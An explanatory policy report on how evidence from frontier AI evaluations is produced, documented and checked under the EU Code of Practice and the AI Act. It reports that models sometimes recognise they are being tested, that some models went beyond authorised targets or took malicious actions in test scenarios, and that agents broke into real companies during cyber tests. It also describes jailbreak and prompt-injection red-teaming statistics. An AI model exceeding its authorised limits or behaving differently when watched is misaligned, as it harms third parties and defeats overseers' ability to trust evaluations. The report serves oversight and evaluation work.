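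At least once, an outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

A clean result on one test can also fail to carry over to another, whether or not awareness is the reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* contrasts this with AISI's simulations, where Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when the instructions were ambiguous about internet access. The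 0% is good evidence about OpenAI's scenario, but it can't support a general claim that Astra stays within its limits.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test prompts in the style of real use and varying their templates. It found that six ways of measuring awareness barely agreed, so a developer should state which kind it measured. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Because those tasks came from real work, the result is probably better evidence of everyday behaviour than an invented scenario would be, but it is weaker evidence about rare situations that the staff never encountered.

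### What a failed attack shows about safeguards

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI does not claim that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards and its tendencies. Appendix 3.3 calls for broad and deep tests of those safeguards, including under deliberate attack.

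Signatories must consider three things about a safeguard, and each needs different evidence. To check whether it works as planned, a company can run ordinary tests, such as confirming that a filter is on in every product and catches plain requests for attack code. To learn whether anyone has got round it, the company needs red-teaming and records of real misuse. The company also has to forecast how likely the safeguard is to become less effective, based partly on how quickly people have broken earlier versions.

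OpenAI's jailbreak tests illustrate how the choice of attack affects the result. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat older GPT models. Astra refused most of them, and the older models did worse. The older models' failures show that the attacks can work, but the comparison favours Astra because the prompts were not written to exploit its weaknesses. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which at least reduces the chance that Astra had learned to resist familiar attacks.

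In a second, more demanding test, attackers could read Astra's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. This is a better measure than an average because an attacker needs only one unsafe answer. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

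The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks of this kind, up from 96.23%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. An attacker who made 330 independent attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that also screen requests in its products, so the tests measure only one layer of protection. If the model lets through 1 attack in 100 and a classifier misses 1 in 100, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. If the same attacks get past both, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. A developer that relies on layered safeguards should therefore test the whole system as well as each layer.

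Now suppose that a red team spends 1,000 hours on the company's hacking safeguards and finds no jailbreaks. By the rule of three, the company can say with 95% confidence that such a team would find fewer than 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 equally skilled people each spent 10 hours attacking the model once it was on sale, that bound would allow up to 300 discoveries.

The calculation also treats every hour as an independent attempt. A team that spends 900 of its hours on variations of one idea has learned much less than the total suggests. The bound applies only to attackers like the testers. For a group that finds flaws ten times as fast, it would rise to one jailbreak every 33 hours.

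The company can strengthen its claim by measuring how well the team finds flaws planted in versions of the system. If the testers usually found such flaws within 20 hours, 1,000 hours on the real system without finding a flaw would be fairly convincing, provided that the planted flaws were about as hard to find as real ones. If they usually missed the planted flaws, the same result would be very weak evidence. The company should also report how many people took part, what access they had and how varied their methods were.

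After any repair, the count of clean testing hours starts again from zero. If the team finds a jailbreak after 600 hours and the company fixes it, only the 400 hours after the fix count as clean testing of the new version. OpenAI re-ran known jailbreaks against Astra and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Re-running old jailbreaks shows whether the fixes still work, but new attacks are needed to find out whether the changes opened other gaps. Outside testers also need time to check repairs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's updated safeguards for that model might be robust, but argued that outside testing before release is of limited use if the testers can't verify that the model is safe.

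The company could defend a claim that a team of known skill, with stated access, found no jailbreak in 1,000 hours of varied attacks on the version due for release, but not a claim that the safeguards are unbreakable. Even the narrower claim may not last, so the Model Report should list the discovery of a jailbreak that the testers missed among the conditions that would invalidate the company's justification.

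## What must be documented so that others can check a result?

If the company published only its total of 1,000 red-team hours without a jailbreak, nobody outside it could tell how varied the attacks were or which version of the model the team attacked. The Code addresses this mostly through a detailed private report to the regulator, and the public gets much less information.

### What the AI Office receives

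Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what a Model Report must contain about evaluations. The signatory has to supply all the results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and it has to describe:

- how it ran the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they involved
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines (people's scores on the same test), where applicable, and across model versions and test settings
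- what access and resources the testers had.

Requiring signatories to report all relevant results makes it harder for them to run 20 tests and report only the 15 with reassuring results, although they initially decide which results are relevant.

For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Random selection matters because a company choosing its own examples would naturally pick ones where the test worked. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If the practice network crashed in six of the company's 40 hacking attempts and the company didn't notice, five random transcripts would include a crashed attempt about 58% of the time, and 15 would include one about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should whenever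 a release depends on the result.

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the report may be up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs only the justification for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, so the evidence from evaluations can arrive three weeks after the model is released.

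### Keeping the record and updating it

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. Part of this is a legal duty even for companies that haven't signed, because Measure 10.1 covers documentation the AI Act requires of every provider of a systemic-risk model, according to the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). The measure does not mention keeping the model or the test software, so it may become impossible to rerun a test even while its description is still available.

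Signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for release. Examples include a serious incident, new tools for the model, or better methods of testing. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that gives reasons for the changes.

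Results can go out of date well within six months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, regularly gives the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Most scores were flat between early October and early November 2026, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rising from about 37% to 57%. Answering more harmless questions is not a sign of danger, but a refusal rate measured at that model's launch would already have been wrong.

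A correction in OpenAI's public change log for its GPT-6 Astra card shows why developers should document test settings. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The difference is small, but readers could not have found the mistake from the scores alone.

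The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Many system cards probably go further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is more than 200 pages long, states which configuration of the model was tested in each section, and links to a redacted risk report.

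### Three ways to check a result

An outsider can check a result by repeating the analysis, re-running the test, or trying to replicate the finding with a new test. The Code defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. This excludes new tests, although they can expose faults that an exact repetition would miss.

| Check | What it needs | What prevents it |
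|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis | The outcome of every attempt, the transcripts and the scoring rules | Reports that give only averages; transcripts with hazardous content |
| Re-run the test | The same model version, tasks, software and settings, and a computing budget | Withdrawn versions; private tests; random variation in the outputs |
| Replicate the finding with a new test | A precise account of the ability and conditions, and access to the model | Vague claims; safeguards that block outside testers |

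Repeating the analysis is the easiest check because it requires no access to the model. An official with the transcripts of all 40 hacking attempts could recount the failures, excluding the six crashes.

Re-running a test is harder, partly because developers keep changing their models. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Someone who tested only the released model could not reproduce the original finding, even though it was apparently correct. Testers may also have to trust the developer about which version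 they have. The results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because the graders, datasets and other details change over time.

Scores vary between runs even when the model and test are identical. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, the scores from two runs will fall within 22 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. A second team therefore needs to decide in advance how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

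Downloadable models avoid some of these problems, since outsiders can keep an unchanged copy. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that the model was probably the best of its kind at coding when it came out.

A different test can change a conclusion, as happened when OpenAI's o3 was tested on virology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when each question had one correct choice. SecureBio later used a harder format that required the model to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. An exact re-run of OpenAI's test would probably have confirmed the tie,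 and readers would still have thought that the new model was no better at virology.

### The STREAM checklist

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* applies mainly to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test.

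| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability and threat scenario concerned; which results would rule the ability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the developer created and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: which model, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
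| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were on and how the testers adapted to them; the techniques used, in sufficient detail |
| Performance | Representative figures such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how the testers got good work from them. Otherwise: why a human baseline would not suit the test, and another point of comparison |
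| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would falsify it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions about near-term performance; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

STREAM covers several things that Measure 7.3 does not name, such as the uncertainty of a score and the agreement between graders. It also covers the time allowed for interpreting results, which is unusual but sensible, because a team that gets its results the day before a launch is unlikely to stop it. The Code is stricter about samples, requiring at least five chosen at random, while STREAM calls for one example, which the developer can choose.

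The standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a well-described but useless test could meet every criterion.

### How complete are published reports?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three public reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them judged each criterion independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

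At least one of the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria counted. The reports' coverage of individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For any single test, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. None of the reports contained an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have falsified its conclusions.

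Some omissions changed how dangerous a model looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Raw scores can mislead in the same way. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 57.4% on a virology test, which looks mediocre without the expert baseline of 22.1%.

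Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, which are very different abilities. One example question, with hazardous details removed, would have settled much of this while keeping the other 32 secret.

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reporting was probably worse. They also predate STREAM, and reporting may have improved since. At least one of the gaps still draws complaints. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained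 that the company had not made clear what number would have reached it.

A more favourable review, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), used AI models to score the completeness of documentation for 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Yet xAI was one of the five developers for which the Future of Life Institute had found no published account of elicitation. Documentation can therefore cover most of the expected topics and still omit what another team would need to check a result.

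Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents they examined. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 labels. With a common template such as STREAM's, readers would at least know where to look.

### One biology test, item by item

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, only to approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses fewer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on eight biological tests, including one that measures knowledge of biological risks. The table compares the requirements of Measure 7.3 with Infobae's account of that test.

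| Item in Measure 7.3 | In Infobae's account of the card |
|---|---|
| Results | 78.3% correct, or 85.0% with every refusal counted as correct; 9.4% of questions refused |
| Tests and tasks | Questions on biological risk, developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific; no number of questions |
| How OpenAI ran the test | The model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts |
| Scoring | How OpenAI treated refusals, but not how it marked the other answers |
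| Elicitation | An adjustment for knowledge that refusals may hide; no prompts or tools |
| Human baseline | None, but an indicative threshold of 80% for "High" ability |
| Other model versions | GPT-6 Astra: 63.3% correct, 29.2% refused |
| Five random samples | None |

Astra and the model it is compared with have identical weights, so the 15-point gap in their scores probably reflects Astra's refusals far more than any difference in knowledge. Anyone who judged Astra's ability by its score of 63.3% would have seriously underestimated it.

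The missing items matter because the adjustment for refusals raises the score from 78.3% to 85.0%, crossing the 80% threshold, and a reader can't reconstruct the adjusted figure. Adding the 9.4% of refusals to the 78.3% of correct answers gives 87.7%, not 85.0%. Simple addition may count some questions twice, because if the model refused a question in only a few of its 32 attempts, its most frequent answer could still have been correct. A reader would need the results for each question to check this.

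The precision of the score also depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around 78.3% would extend about 8 points either way, too wide to show which side of the threshold the model was on. With 1,000 questions, it would extend about 2.6 points.

The card's section on the test may include some of these details, and the unredacted Model Report may include more. The gaps do little harm here because OpenAI treated the model as having High ability after it passed the thresholds on three of four tests. If OpenAI had used the 78.3% to claim that the model lacked the ability, readers would have had good reason to insist on the missing details.

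### Checking a test that stays secret

A developer with good reasons to keep its test questions private can still let others check them, most simply by giving the test to the AI Office. A recital of the Code confirms that the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to whatever signatories submit. Officials could read the questions, inspect transcripts and recompute the scores. How useful this check is depends on whether the office has people who can recognise a poor virology question.

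With the developer's permission, an outside group can also re-run the test or run secret tests of its own. SecureBio runs secret tests and publishes technical reports with its methods, benchmark results and limitations. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves hazardous details out of its public report should give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party. The statement is more useful if the third party specifies exactly what it checked. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that it only read a summary. Readers can judge the result better from a statement such as "we re-graded 200 answers and disagreed with four".

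Held-out questions help detect whether a model was trained on the answers. A developer could split a test at random, publish one half and keep the other private. If later models do much better on the published half, they were probably trained on it.

Another way is to use answers that nobody has published. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. The model is very unlikely to have memorised the results, but the test will lose this advantage as the academics publish them. The sample of 21 results is also small.

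Developers can also publish their test software while keeping the questions private. If a company released the code that runs and scores its hacking tasks, along with a few harmless examples, outsiders could look for grading errors without seeing the real tasks. Open-source tools shared by several developers would get more scrutiny and make scores easier to compare. The Code encourages this in a recital on the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Before testing begins, the company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the company had not replaced inconvenient questions.

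### Is it safe to publish more?

Some details are dangerous to publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards could cause harm if it leaked. It suggests restricting access to high-risk reports and redacting sensitive information that is not essential to the results. Publishing a whole test also makes it less reliable for evaluating later models.

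The argument for publication is that companies have abused private evidence before. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the examples of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Volkswagen's cars passed the official laboratory tests and road tests exposed the problem, which is a reason not to rely only on official tests. Publication can also catch honest mistakes, because more experts can examine the evidence.

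Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a reader should be able to follow a system card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's own judgement. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, also argues for evidence that others can examine and challenge. It has launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and releases the results under an open licence. The company has a commercial interest in safety testing, but says it funds the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control.

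Danger is a convincing reason to withhold a fairly short list of items: the hazardous questions, the transcripts that answer them, working jailbreaks and some elicitation methods. It is not a reason to withhold the number of questions, the confidence interval, the model version or the rate of agreement between graders, since publishing these would neither help anyone make a virus nor invalidate the test. Developers should publish them by default and give a reason for any exception.

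Elicitation is the hardest case. If the company built software that doubled its model's success rate at hacking, another team would need that software to re-run the test, but criminals would also want it to make the model better at hacking. The company should publish the general type of method, the budget and the size of the improvement, and give the software only to the AI Office and a trusted tester. Readers would have to take part of the result on trust, but they would know which part and who had checked it.

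## Who checks the evidence, and under which laws?

If the company shares its hacking software only with the AI Office and a trusted tester, the public has to rely on them to check the evidence. The Code sets conditions for outside testers, and the AI Act lets the AI Office demand information and test models itself. American state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and set few requirements for the quality of the evidence.

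### When the Code requires outside testing

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. This applies to each systemic risk in a full assessment, so a company that hires a biosecurity group still needs an external evaluator to test for cyber offence. External tests must be as rigorous as the company's own. The appendix does not specify how much of the testing external evaluators must do, so a company that runs 30 cyber evaluations itself might comply by commissioning one external evaluation.

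A qualified evaluator has significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. To count as independent, it must not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The signatory must not control the evaluator's conclusions, and contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies should prevent such control.

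The definition doesn't specify when a fee makes a tester financially dependent on the company. A tester that earns 60% of its income from the company can't afford to lose the contract, even if it owns no shares, whereas one that earns 2% can.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. Their suggestions included clearer criteria for financial and management independence. Scoring is suitable because independence is a matter of degree. But if the office simply adds the scores together, a highly qualified group that gets most of its income from the developer could still get a good total. Separate minimum scores for qualifications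 and independence would prevent that.

### What evaluators may see

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers:

| What the signatory must provide | How it could help someone testing for hacking |
|---|---|
| Adequate access to the model, including its internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate | Look for signs that the model recognised the test |
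| The version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to |
| Information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data and past results | Check whether the model had already seen the tasks |
| Enough time, with at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations | Find faults in the practice network and repeat the runs |
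| Enough computing power, staff and engineering support | Give the model long attempts and fix software errors |

Many outside tests are "black-box" tests, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators also need to study a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. The case is strongest when a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, since its answers alone may not reveal the reason for its behaviour.

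The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave a company room to refuse access. The company must either describe in its Model Report the access it gave evaluators, or have the evaluators report this directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting is better when the company and the evaluators disagree about whether the access was sufficient.

Signatories may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise a company could read the questions and train its model to pass the test.

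A company can release a model against an outside evaluator's advice, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision. It must also supply any available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. Evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

### Releasing a model without outside testing

A signatory can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Suppose the company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its coding model. The exemption applies if three conditions hold:

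1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new version to cause harm.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of hacking, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. The company has no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the comparison.

This saves evaluators from testing every minor variant, but it relies on a reference model that may never have had an outside test. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

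Small increases could also add up. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than the last, and the company dismissed each rise as harmless, the fifth would be 10 points above the original. The text is unclear on whether an exempted model can serve as the reference for the next one. A careful company would compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had tested.

A signatory may also proceed without outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A signatory that uses this exemption must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions.

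This exception could reward a company for making an unattractive offer. If the company proposed a low fee, one week of access and tight limits on publication, qualified groups might well decline. One week would usually fall short of what the Code promises evaluators, but the AI Office would only discover the problem if it asked about the terms. It should ask for the text of the call and for any offers that evaluators turned down. (The office may help smaller firms to find evaluators.)

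### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also provides for independent evaluation after a model reaches the market. Signatories must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' written reasoning where available. They must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

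A signatory also may not retaliate against evaluators by suing them or cutting off their access because of their testing or what they publish, provided they meet several conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

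Free access helps critics whom the company would never have hired. If a university team found a jailbreak that the company's 1,000 hours of red-teaming had missed, the company could not suppress the result by ending a contract. The team would still need money for its staff. Its findings would come too late for the original release decision, but they could force the company to update its Model Report or restrict the model.

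### What outside evaluators got in 2026

SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 15 business days, compared with the Code's example of 20. SecureBio already had its biology tests, so it probably needed less time than a team starting from nothing. But it had even less time with the updated variant.

AISI was able to test the two Astra models without their cyber safeguards, which is the kind of access the Code recommends for testing an ability. But METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores for its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. An independent judgement based on a developer's data is still useful, but the evaluator can't find errors in data it has no means of checking.

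Governments can also restrict access to models. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official thought this could happen again. European regulators may therefore have to judge some of the most capable models without being able to test them promptly, even if the developer is willing to cooperate.

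### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation goes further than a pre-release test. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators extended, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

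An ordinary evaluator of the 40 hacking tasks would get access to the model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator could also ask the engineers why they chose those tasks, read the logs of earlier runs and notice if the company had quietly dropped ten tasks that the model solved. It could also examine models that the company uses internally but does not sell, which can cause harm too but are missed by most outside tests.

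Evaluators who work inside a company for months may start to see its staff as colleagues or hope for a job there, and both are risks. The European Commission has asked experts whether such evaluators need cooling-off periods (a wait before they may work for the company) or regular rotation. It has also asked what evaluators should be free to publish, including what access they requested but did not get. The AI Office plans to discuss these questions at an online workshop in January 2027.

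The pledges will be much more useful if evaluators can publish a list of the requests that companies refused. A statement such as "we asked for the incident logs and the company declined" reveals no dangerous information, and it helps readers judge how far to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

### When a test harms outsiders

Several tests in 2026 reached real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anadolu Agency described those tests as misconfigured. In September, Soares reported that Google had made a similar admission about a Gemini model and three more companies.

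These developers had plenty of money and technical skill. AISI, one of the most experienced outside evaluators, also had an incident in which agents in its cyber tests acted against real people. A good reputation is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator can contain the systems it tests.

The Code's list of qualifications requires information security, which most obviously means protecting confidential information, and experience in model evaluation, but it does not mention containment by name. The AI Office could add a containment check to its scoring system. Before a risky test, someone outside the testing team would confirm that the test environment is properly isolated, staff are monitoring the model as it runs, and a named person can stop it.

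An evaluator's safety record is a poor substitute for that check. If a group has run 50 cyber tests without an incident, the rule of three shows only that its incident rate is below about 6% per test. Even that bound assumes that future tests will resemble past ones, which is unlikely as models become more capable.

Monitoring a test can conflict with keeping it independent. The developer is often best placed to notice that its model has gone beyond the test, but it needs permission to store or analyse the test data. The evaluator could permit automatic safety alerts while keeping its questions and results from the people who train the model. The evaluator and developer should agree on this in the contract before the test starts.

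A containment failure can also invalidate the cyber score. If a model reaches a real network, the company can no longer claim to have measured performance in the test environment it described. The incident is still evidence about the model's conduct.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. It can start by requesting documents and other information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, if the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it can also withdraw or recall a model.

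Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies when a company ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August looks too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

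One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it was not satisfied with the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents.

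By early October, the Commission had sent more than 30 requests, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A request can lead to an investigation, but it does not establish that a company broke the law or what the AI Office considers rigorous. Developers will learn more about the office's standards when it accepts or rejects a particular piece of evidence and explains why.

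### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Four members of the European Parliament argue that the Act does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Article 2(8) partly supports them because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

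An agent that escapes from a laboratory test has clearly had effects in the real world, but the test may still not count as one "in real-world conditions", a term that suggests a planned trial. The Code is broader than the Act because it commits signatories to managing risks throughout development. It also calls for an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's legal scope.

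The dispute affects what evidence the AI Office can demand. If its powers begin only when a company sells a model, it may still obtain test records relevant to the released version. It would have much less power over a model that the company uses only internally, even if that model had caused an incident.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office employs about 125 people, who also work on matters other than safety. When the Code came out, the chairs who had drafted its safety chapter supported a proposal for 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts, on the model of Britain's AISI.

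Staff numbers matter because checking evidence takes skilled work. Suppose 10 companies each submit a Model Report on a major new model every six months, with 30 evaluations in each report, for a total of 600 evaluations a year. If a specialist needs two days to examine each evaluation properly, reading them all takes 1,200 working days, or five to six full-time specialists. Re-running even a tenth of the tests could take far longer. On these invented figures, the office could probably read everything with a modest team but independently test very little.

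The office is trying to increase its capacity. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower can be more useful than another person reading a company's report, because a whistleblower can disclose tests the company left out of it. etailment adds that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

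### What American laws require

A law can hold a developer to its own published framework, or it can set a standard that the evidence must meet. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run 40 hacking tasks once each before every release. If it runs only 30, it breaks the first kind of law. It may break the second kind even if it runs all 40, because one attempt at each task is too little evidence.

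| Rule | Main evidence required | Who can check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, backed by the AI Act | Evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour, outside testing and a Model Report | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments | The state attorney general |
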